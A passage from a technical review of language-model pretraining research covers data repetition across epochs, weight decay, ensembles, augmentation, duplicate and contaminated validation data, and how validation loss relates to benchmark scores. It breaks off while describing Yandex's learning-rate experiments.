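For 200 million parameters, 1 billion unique tokens and 4 epochs, z = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. The simplest penalty from Lovelace and colleagues gives 0.014 nats for the same case. Part of the difference probably comes from weight decay, which Chai and Xiong did not use.

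The quantity z also equals epochs × (epochs − 1), divided by the tokens per parameter. Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 at any model size, apart from a correction for embeddings. The 2023 experiments that found that four epochs did almost no harm used close to 20 tokens per parameter. At 80 tokens per parameter, four epochs give a z of 0.15 and an excess loss of about 0.003 bits per byte.

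Chai and Xiong estimated the value of repeated tokens by working out how many new tokens would have given the same loss. A model with 59 million parameters trained twice on 25 billion tokens did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion new tokens. The second pass was therefore equivalent to 21.2 billion new tokens, or 0.85 for each repeated one. This estimate is fragile because loss barely changes with more data at that point. An error of 0.002 bits per byte in the measured loss would put the value anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

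In the main experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens at every ratio of tokens to parameters. Averaged over all the repeats in eight epochs, a repeated token was worth zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 new tokens at 300.

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

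critical epoch count = 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

For the example model, which trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 5.5 uses of the same text before overfitting. That is slightly high, since the measured counts were 4.0 to 5.3 for ratios up to 20. They rose to about 7 or 8 at 100 tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 at 300, and they hardly depended on model size. The count rises because more text per parameter reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of new text.

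Repeated text still has some value at the critical count, so validation loss starts to rise later. Each extra epoch adds tokens per parameter, which raises the critical count for the example model, and by the formula the run reaches it at about 6 epochs. On 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong measured the lowest loss at 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at 8 for one with 252 million, so a model with 200 million would probably reach its minimum at around 10.

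The count is more useful for deciding how to spend extra compute on a fixed corpus. According to the fitted curves, a developer should increase model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, until the run is close to the critical count. For 1 billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss was at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. More compute didn't help within the range of sizes and ratios tested, though it may outside that range. The 2.2-billion-parameter model that Lovelace and colleagues tested was trained on less than one token per parameter.

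The recent study *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reached the opposite conclusion, that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. It estimated that value from a fitted law. When Chai and Xiong tried the same method, tiny errors in loss caused large errors in the estimates, and the trend in their data disappeared. *Bridging* also tuned weight decay for each run, so the two studies may describe different training recipes.

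### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Researchers have disagreed about this mostly because they held different things fixed when they increased model size. Chai and Xiong tried the main options:

| Held fixed as the model grows | Result |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Best epoch count fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Best epoch count stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
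| Total tokens per parameter (20), with half the budget from a small set repeated eight times | Repetition cost 21% to 33% less at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

The formula for z accounts for all of these. If the example model doubles to 400 million parameters on the same 1 billion tokens, z doubles to 1.2 and the excess loss from four epochs rises from 0.012 to 0.025 bits per byte. If the corpus doubles as well, z returns to 0.6 and the excess loss to 0.012. Larger models do slightly better in the last row because embeddings make up a smaller share of their parameters.

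Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that repetition harms larger models more, but they kept the corpus fixed. The corpus was also fixed, at a billion tokens, for the autoregressive models whose benchmark results got worse between 1 and 8 billion parameters. If the corpus grows with the model, the number of epochs can stay roughly the same, at least for web text. On code, the best number of epochs fell from 3.1 to 2.5 even when the corpus grew with the model.

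The effect of corpus size on the best number of epochs is less settled. For an 85-million-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that the best number fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew from 10 to 100 million tokens. The formulas from Chai and Xiong and from Lovelace and colleagues both predict a rise. Yang and colleagues used a constant learning rate and at most about one unique token per parameter, and either could explain the difference.

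### What the counts leave out

The best number of epochs varies widely even between similar models:

| Source | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 146 million | 100 million | 59 |
| *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* | 150 million | 75 million | 16 |
| Yang and colleagues | 85 million | 100 million | about 9 |

These teams used different web corpora, architectures and optimizer settings, and none of them isolated what caused the gap. A developer therefore can't safely copy an epoch count from another team's recipe. A few short runs on the developer's own corpus are a better guide.

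The 2023 experiments also showed double descent. Among models trained on 100 million tokens, the loss was higher at 200 epochs than in shorter runs, then lower again in longer runs. A second descent can therefore happen in a language model, although the 100-epoch run in the previous section showed no sign of one. Lovelace and colleagues note that their law doesn't describe this effect.

The spacing of the repeats matters too. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, going through each chunk of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole corpus repeatedly, a far larger increase than four well-spaced epochs caused. Changing the order of the chunks between epochs made almost no difference.

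The number of times a text can be repeated before a model overfits also depends on the kind of text. After 16 epochs, a 59-million-parameter model trained on GitHub code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the same model trained on books showed no rise. Across seven sources, repetition did more harm on text with a more predictable mix of tokens. A single epoch count for a mixed corpus is therefore likely to be too high for the code and too low for the books.

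### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay probably adds less computation than any other way to delay overfitting, since it adds almost none. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the fitted penalty P fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. But with a single epoch, the higher value gave a higher loss at every compute budget. It helps only when the text is repeated enough for the smaller penalty to make up for that increase in loss.

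They used their law to predict the budget at which it would start to pay, about 3 × 10^18 operations for 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 for 500 million. They then trained models on both sides, each with the size and epoch count that the law recommended for its setting:

| Unique tokens | Operations | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
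| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The two weight decay settings performed similarly near the predicted budgets, but stronger weight decay was clearly better beyond them. With ordinary weight decay, tripling the compute on 250 million tokens improved perplexity by only about 1%.

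Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each. When they tuned weight decay too, the best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, over 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest models. The loss then kept falling with size up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is 7 parameters for each unique token. The large models had therefore overfit in the first set of runs because weight decay was too low. Nakkiran and colleagues had found something similar in ridge regression, where the best penalty removed the double descent peak.

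Strong weight decay doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues found no benefit from it when they continued pretraining an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text.

### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, also overfits later than a single model. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the best number of epochs grew as the number of models to the power 0.27, which means about 45% more epochs for four models than for one. Across a range of model sizes, four-model ensembles had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than single models that were wider or deeper and used the same training compute.

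Kim and colleagues fitted curves to a few points from their runs on 200 million tokens and extrapolated them to unlimited compute. The best ordinary recipe reached a loss of 3.75. The estimated limit was 3.43 for a single, ever-larger model with tuned weight decay, and 3.17 for an ensemble of ever more and ever larger models. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the ensemble limit. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text.

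The models in the best ensembles used more epochs and less weight decay than the best single model. An ensemble trained with the best single model's settings will probably do worse than one whose models each overfit a little.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but distillation can recover most of the benefit in a single model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best normally trained model of that size. The student did better than its teacher even when the teacher was a single model of the same size. This is surprising, because the generated text contains nothing the teacher didn't already have. One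 explanation they cite is that the student, with its own random starting weights, in effect forms an ensemble with its teacher.

On the mathematical text, eight copies of the Llama model trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks. A single model trained once on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as 17.5 times better use of the data. That figure overstates how much repetition and averaging contributed, because the comparison model kept its original training settings. Smaller batches alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

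### Changing the text on each pass

Another way to delay overfitting is to alter the text each time the model trains on it, so that memorizing the exact tokens helps less. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, several kinds of alteration gave the 150-million-parameter model a lower minimum loss at a later epoch:

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
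|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and sometimes predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Combining methods did not always help. Replacing 15% of tokens while training the model to predict further ahead gave 3.995, hardly better than changing nothing, probably because the wrong tokens removed context needed for the harder task. Moving a passage's middle section to the end, a common way to train models to fill gaps in code, didn't delay overfitting at all.

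Chai and Xiong cut the same text into tokens differently on each pass. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at 4 epochs and lowered it by 0.154 at 16, so it is worth using only when the text is repeated many times.

Masked-diffusion training provides this variety because the model fills in a different random selection of hidden tokens each time. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens in total, using various mixtures of next-token prediction and masked diffusion. Models trained only on next-token prediction overfitted when the corpus was repeated about 32 times or more, but not when it was repeated 16 times or fewer. At 128 repetitions, a model trained on both objectives learned quickly and did not overfit. It can still generate text from left to right without extra computation.

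Pure diffusion models tolerate far more repetition. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a law in which the best number of epochs grows as U^0.39/N^0.55, so more text allows more epochs and a larger model allows fewer, as in Chai and Xiong's results. They calculate that a model with 10 billion parameters could go through 1 trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss rose. This is an extrapolation, and testing it would take more than 100 times the compute used for Chinchilla. To make the best use of a given compute budget in a single pass, diffusion models need 2 to 5 times as much text as next-token models, so they are a poor choice when text is plentiful.

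### Small experiments and large models

Nearly all these results come from small models. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained for no more than 16 epochs, and tested it on models with up to 5 billion. Chai and Xiong's largest model had 2 billion parameters, and the augmentation study used only 150-million-parameter models and a corpus of 75 million tokens. Muennighoff's team used the largest models, at 8.7 billion parameters, but their formula can't predict overfitting.

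The formulas give rough estimates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on a corpus of 15 trillion unique tokens. A second epoch would give a z of about 0.03 and an excess loss of about 0.0004 bits per byte, far too little to notice. The critical count would be between 7 and 8 epochs. These figures could be well off, because the model has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest in Chai and Xiong's experiments. They suggest that a developer who ran out of new text at this scale could repeat all of it once or twice without much risk of overfitting, though each extra pass would use as much compute as the first.

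## Why can validation loss miss poor training data?

Developers usually draw the validation set at random from the training corpus, so it has the same faults as the corpus. A model that learns to predict junk gets a lower validation loss, and so does a model that memorizes a page with copies in both sets. Comparing the losses of models trained on different corpora doesn't solve the problem, because some text is easier to predict than other text.

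### Learning to predict junk

Suppose 20% of the tokens in a web corpus come from template pages, such as flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities and dates, and 80% come from ordinary prose. The validation set has the same mixture. Early in training, the loss is 3.0 nats on the templates and 2.5 on the prose, which averages 2.6. The model then learns the templates, and its loss on them falls to 0.5. The average falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.1, although the model predicts prose no better than before. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the data for a 1-billion-parameter model from 20 to 40 billion tokens reduces the loss by only about a sixth of that 0.5-nat drop.

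False statements can have the same effect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) describe a model trained on many copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen", which they expect to learn the wrong capital. If the validation set contains the same mistake, learning it lowers the validation loss. To estimate how common such errors are, they collected web pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 pages per question supported it and at most 0.2 contradicted it. The study was very brief, but it suggests that plain falsehoods are a smaller problem in web text than junk.

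### Some text is easier to predict

The loss on a text has two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + cost of the model's wrong probabilities

The entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. It depends only on the text and is low for templates and high for varied prose. When two models are tested on the same text, the entropy is the same for both, so any difference in loss comes from the models. If each model is tested on text from its own corpus, the difference in loss also includes the difference in entropy between the two corpora.

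If the developer in the example removes the template pages and draws a new validation set from the cleaned corpus, the same model's loss rises from 2.1 to 2.5. Suppose training on the cleaner data also improves the model, so that its loss on prose falls to 2.4. The developer then sees 2.4 for the clean corpus and 2.1 for the dirty one, and might conclude that cleaning made the model worse.

Using one validation set for both corpora is better, but not if that set has the faults that cleaning removed from one of them. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens of the web corpus C4, with and without extra deduplication. On ordinary C4 validation text, the models trained on deduplicated text had the higher loss. A likely reason is that the validation text still contained the kind of repeated pages that deduplication had removed from training.

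### Copies in both sets

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured how many validation examples in four standard datasets were near-copies of training examples. The share was 4.6% in C4, 14.35% in the news corpus RealNews, 4.92% in a set of single news sentences and 0.72% in Wikipedia. One 61-word sentence about wedding ideas appeared 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set.

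If a model has memorized the copied 4.6% and its loss is zero on that text and 2.5 on everything else, its average loss is about 0.12 nats lower than it would be on new text. That difference is larger than the gain from doubling the data in the Chinchilla example. A developer choosing between two settings could therefore pick the one that memorizes more, a bias Lee and colleagues warn about. In their tests, removing the duplicates from training did not make perplexity worse, and in some cases lowered it by up to 10%.

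Recent datasets vary widely in how much their validation text overlaps with their training text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* took its validation text from a different part of a filtered web corpus, and no web address appeared in both sets. Still, 45 validation documents, about 0.8%, had exact copies in the training set, mostly boilerplate pages published at different addresses. The team did not search further for near-copies, so the full overlap was probably larger. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918. Its builders removed near-duplicates and then checked a sample of 2,944 documents, of which about 6% still had at least half of their content in the training set. Their method would also miss the overlap between two editions of one book if one was a clean transcription and the other a faulty scan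 in old spelling.

Smaller datasets can have much more overlap between training and validation data. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examined a collection of original posts and altered versions of them. After a random split, 29% of validation records had a near-copy in the training set. Keeping each post and its altered versions on the same side of the split, and using only original posts for validation, cut this to 0.35%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 35% of the validation set in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, had a copy or near-copy in the training set. Many of these were standard forms and invoices. A new random split of RVL-CDIP would not help, because the copies are spread throughout the collection.

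### A small pool of documents repeated many times

Duplicates inside the training set can also harm a model, even when the validation set is clean. In a badly deduplicated corpus, a few documents appear many times and the rest appear once, whereas repeating the whole corpus repeats every document equally.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) first studied the effect of repeated data systematically in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of those tokens, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition.

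Validation loss also understated how much repeated data damaged models' ability to copy text. Researchers tested this by giving the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. With only 3% of training tokens repeated, and at the worst number of repeats, a model could copy only as well as a normal model a third of its size. Its test loss matched that of a normal model at most 15% smaller.

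Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the harm from repeated data in terms of compute. They trained six models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web text. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents used once, and the other 10% came from a small pool of documents replayed many times and mixed in at random. They kept the total number of tokens fixed and varied only the size of the pool and the number of replays. For the largest model, the repeated share was about 690 million tokens, which could be 69 million tokens replayed 10 times or 690,000 tokens replayed 1,000 times. They tested each finished model on about 150 million held-out tokens.

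For every model size, the loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than in a run without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The loss peaked with a pool of about 50,000 tokens replayed about 1,400 times for the smallest model, and about 4.5 million tokens replayed about 155 times for the largest.

### Turning loss into wasted compute

A 3% rise in loss looks small, and a developer without a clean run for comparison might not notice it. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore asked how much compute a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to the final losses of six clean runs, one for each model size, all at 20 tokens per parameter:

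L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

C is the training compute in operations, and 2.365 is the loss floor. Solving the formula for C gives the compute a clean run would need to reach a given loss. Dividing the compute needed to match the repeated run's loss by the compute that run used gives the useful share, and they call the remainder compute-equivalent loss.

The largest model used about 1.42 × 10^19 operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93 nats. More compute can reduce only the 0.56 nats above the floor. At the worst repeat count, the loss above the floor was about 0.64 nats, which is 13.5% more. Since this part of the loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.317, a clean run would reach the same loss with about 1.135^(−1/0.317), or 67%, of the compute, so the repeated run wasted about 33%.

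| Parameters | Compute wasted at the worst repeat count |
|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% |
| 48 million | 19% |
| 63 million | 21% |
| 93 million | 21% |
| 153 million | 26% |
| 344 million | 33% |

The waste grows with model size partly because larger models are closer to the lowest achievable loss, where each further reduction takes more compute. By the same formula, the smallest model's 19% waste corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.17 nats, or 3.5%. The largest model's loss rose by only about 0.08 nats, or 2.6%, but its waste was far greater.

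The percentages depend on the fitted floor. An error of 1% in the distance between the loss and the floor changes the useful share by about 3%. Raising the floor by 0.05 nats while keeping the other constants fixed would cut the largest model's estimated waste from 33% to about 13%. Refitting would change the other constants too and cancel much of that drop, and Chudnovsky and colleagues report that the 33% changed little when they left out one clean run at a time. But they fitted three constants to six points, and the curve misses those points by up to about 0.015 nats, which could move the estimate by around 5 percentage points. They treat the peak at moderate repeat counts as the firm result and the percentages as rough estimates.

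They also write that the smaller models' estimates are less certain because those models are closer to the floor. But their formula puts smaller models farther from the floor, since it gives the smallest one a loss of 4.8, far above the floor of 2.365.

### Why middling repeat counts do the most damage

With few repeats, the pool of repeated documents is large and each document has little extra influence, so training is almost normal. With thousands of repeats, the pool is so small that the model can memorize it using little of its capacity. In between, the pool is too big to memorize with so little capacity, and each document appears often enough to distort what the model learns.

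Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this in a linear model that is given only some of the features that determine the answer. In any single example, the missing features shift the answer up or down, and the model wrongly attributes the shift to the features it has. Across many different examples, these errors tend to cancel. But r copies of one example all carry the same error, so its effect on the error variance grows with r², while the information from the available features grows only with r. In simulations with a fixed share of repeated data, the harm peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, and the most harmful pool of repeated examples was larger for models given more features.

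The peak is closely related to double descent. Hernandez and colleagues found the most damage where the training loss on the repeated part approached zero, roughly where the model becomes able to memorize it. Developers who know which documents are repeated can therefore track the training loss on them separately.

These results all come from small models, one architecture, one corpus and single training runs. The fitted formula for the worst repeat count, 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96), falls to a single repeat at about 60 billion parameters, so it can't hold for the largest models. Text repeated only a few times also does much less harm. When Chai and Xiong filled half of the training budget with repeated text, using it twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte, and using it eight times raised the loss by 0.022 to 0.034.

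### Better data with a higher loss

Ni and colleagues also ran their 96-epoch experiment with 1-billion-parameter models on low-, medium- and high-quality samples of the same web corpus. Benchmark scores rose with data quality for both autoregressive and diffusion models, but the medium-quality data gave the lowest validation loss, so a developer choosing by loss would have rejected the high-quality data.

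All the models had the same validation set, text from C4, so differences in entropy can't explain the result. Ni and colleagues blame overconfidence, which is plausible after 96 epochs. The medium-quality text may also have been the most similar to C4. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in models trained without repeating any data, so memorizing repeated text is an unlikely cause there. They studied a common kind of filter, which trains a classifier to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web text, uses it to score every web page, and keeps only the top-scoring fraction. They applied this filter to the open corpus RedPajama-V2 with several trusted sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered data.

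Stricter filtering generally gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the loss on the trusted documents usually fell and then rose as the filter got stricter. For two of the trusted sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

Sorting the trusted documents into ten groups by classifier score revealed the cause. As the filter got stricter, the loss kept falling on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom one. The classifier gives high scores to pages that are likely among the trusted documents and unlikely among ordinary web pages, so the trusted documents it scores highest are those least like the web. Those documents resembled the benchmark questions more closely. The average loss over the whole trusted set hid the improvement.

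### Filters and the amount of compute

A filter that helps a small training run can hurt a larger one. Mohri and colleagues trained models on raw samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions. They measured average loss on three outside validation sets: ordinary web text, educational web text and synthetic textbooks. With a 670-million-token sample, the raw text gave the worst loss when compute was low, but it beat all five filtered versions when there was enough compute and the model had at least 330 million parameters. The trend was the same on all three validation sets.

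The filtered versions kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens, so models trained on the strictest ones repeated a small amount of text many times. The result therefore partly reflects the effect of running out of data, and it doesn't mean that filtering is useless today. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the raw archive of 240 trillion tokens would give better results than training on data from one standard filter only at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs by the estimate they use.

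### Checks that reveal poor data

The simplest check is to test every model on the same text, chosen for quality and taken from outside all the candidate corpora. In the template example, this test would show that cleaning improved the prose loss from 2.5 to 2.4. Ni and colleagues' result shows that one set of web text isn't enough, so it is safer to use several different sets, as Mohri and colleagues did. The next section covers which text best predicts a model's abilities.

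Reporting the loss separately for each source reveals problems that an average hides. In the template example, it would show 0.5 on the templates and 2.5 on the prose, so the developer would know where the improvement came from. Splitting the loss by position in the document also helps. When Mohri and colleagues added text with shuffled words to their raw sample, using twice as much shuffled text as raw text, a 330-million-parameter model eventually got a lower average loss. The advantage disappeared when they measured only the first token of each document, where the model can't yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

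The gap between training and validation loss is a poor way to detect bad data. When Chai and Xiong repeated each chunk of the corpus several times in a row, the gap nearly closed even though the loss on new text rose.

To remove copies across the split, developers compare short sequences of words or tokens, since exact matching misses pages that differ by a date or a name. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a validation or test sample. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes removing near-duplicates from the entire corpus, partly to keep the development sets clean. Lee and colleagues deleted the training copy and kept the validation one, which leaves the validation set unchanged for later comparisons. When documents are known to share an origin, such as altered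 versions of one post, keeping them all on the same side of the split also prevents overlap from rewordings that sequence matching misses.

The most direct check of training data is to train a small model on each candidate corpus and compare the models on tasks. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, using 25 corpora made by mixing, filtering and deduplicating open datasets, and models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It scored every model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of corpora, it checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small runs used about 2% of the compute of a large one.

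Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes did no better than this simple ranking. The choice of benchmark mattered more than the choice of method. School science questions were informative even with very small models, while a test of yes-or-no reading questions was nearly useless until the models were as large as the target model. On some tests, the probability a small model gave to the right answer was a better guide than its accuracy. Randomness alone could make the accuracy of large runs on the same corpus differ by as much as 2 percentage points, so some pairs of corpora are too close to rank reliably.

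Nait Saada and colleagues suggest also testing each small model on the other corpus. If a model trained on corpus A predicts corpus B better than a model trained on B does, there is little reason to train on B, provided A has enough text. When they made worse versions of a corpus by shuffling the tokens in some documents, models trained on cleaner versions usually predicted even the dirtier text better than models trained on it did. The result changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The classifier filter did not show the same pattern, so its scores measure something narrower than general quality.

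Small models are least reliable for choosing between corpora that differ greatly in size. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a 15-million-parameter model never did better when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, while models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did. A developer planning a run that will use up its text should therefore test models of several sizes to see whether the gap between the corpora shrinks as the models grow.

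## Which held-out text predicts what a model can do?

Among models trained on the same data, a much lower loss on held-out training text usually goes with better benchmark scores. The link is much weaker between models trained on different data, and in one large project held-out loss also did not work for choosing the learning rate. Some developers therefore measure loss on other text, which they choose or write so that the loss follows benchmark scores more closely.

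### A law from loss to benchmark error

Gadre and colleagues, who predicted the loss of overtrained models from small runs, also predicted their benchmark scores. They trained 104 models on three large corpora and compared each model's loss on C4 with its average error on 17 standard tasks. The results followed a simple curve:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the validation loss, ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Since e^L is the perplexity, the formula is a power law in perplexity.

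With the invented constants ε = 0.90, k = 2.0 and γ = 0.7, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 cuts the average error from 65.5% to 63.7%, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2.4 cuts the error from 55.2% to 52.7%. The same drop in loss therefore reduces error more when the loss is already lower. Very small models sit on the flat part of the curve, so their scores give little information about larger models.

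The team predicted the score of a future run by using a scaling law to predict its loss, then putting that loss into the formula. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, the predicted average error was off by 3.6% of its true value, which would be 1.8 percentage points if the true error were 50%. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, it was off by 0.05% of its true value. The experiments used to make these predictions took 20 times less compute than the larger run.

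The 0.05% was probably partly luck. When the team left a single 1.4-billion-parameter run out of the fit, the error of that prediction rose to 10.64%. Predictions for single tasks were also much worse than predictions for the average. These are the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models:

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
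| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

Averaging over tasks makes predictions more accurate because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If predictions for single tasks were typically off by 8 points in unrelated directions, the average over 17 tasks would be off by about 2. A developer who cares about one ability, such as writing code, doesn't benefit from this averaging.

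The tasks were also fairly easy. Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier work on predicting benchmark scores had not covered hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### Evidence that the link is general

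The formula connects models of different sizes trained for different lengths of time, and later work extended the link to models trained on different kinds of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that benchmark results followed a single curve against validation loss, whether models had trained on new text, repeated text or paraphrases. A separate language model had written the paraphrases, turning documents into questions and answers, tables or mathematical text. The curve therefore held across a large change in the form of the training text, though all of it came from one corpus and the largest model had only 600 million parameters.

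In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pretraining data determine the relation between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another dataset or task. Changing the model size, tokenizer or optimizer settings generally had little effect, as did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture. This is why Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, use loss as a stand-in for ability only when the training data stay the same. They call the link between loss and ability the perplexity-capability correspondence.

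### Evidence against it

In an earlier paper with the same first author, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They reanalyzed Gadre and colleagues' results separately for all 46 tasks on which those models had scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

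This is consistent with the original result, which concerned an average over 17 selected tasks, but it means a developer can't assume the formula holds for a particular task without checking.

The choice of validation text can change which models look better at a given loss. The 2025 analysis compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using two validation sets, one from C4 and one of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code, the C4 models looked much better, with higher scores even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation set, and the C4 models looked better with code.

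A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. Suppose two models have these losses:

| | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Loss on 90% web, 10% code | Loss on half web, half code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.37 | 1.85 |

Model A does better on the mostly-web set and model B on the even mixture, although neither model has changed. Each average is correct for its own text, but neither average shows that A is better at web text and B at code. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that most methods for choosing a training mixture are guided by validation loss, so a validation set that covers too few kinds of text can mislead all of those methods.

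Experimental details also affect how well loss predicts test scores. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that both Gadre's team and the *DataDecide* team had tested, and plotted both sets of models' scores against their loss on C4. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one set and an irregular one in the other, possibly because the two teams had offered different numbers of answer choices.

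### How Yandex chose a learning rate

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex, gives a clear practical example. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and its main training run covered 17.5 trillion tokens. Trying many settings at that scale would have been too expensive, so Yandex used small runs to predict the best learning rate and batch size.

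The team trained models with about 5 and 10 billion total parameters on 100 to 600 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they tried different learning rates and batch sizes, fitted a smooth surface to the resulting losses, and found its lowest point. They then worked out how that point moved with scale and extrapolated to the planned run. At first they measured loss the conventional way, on documents held out from the training corpus.

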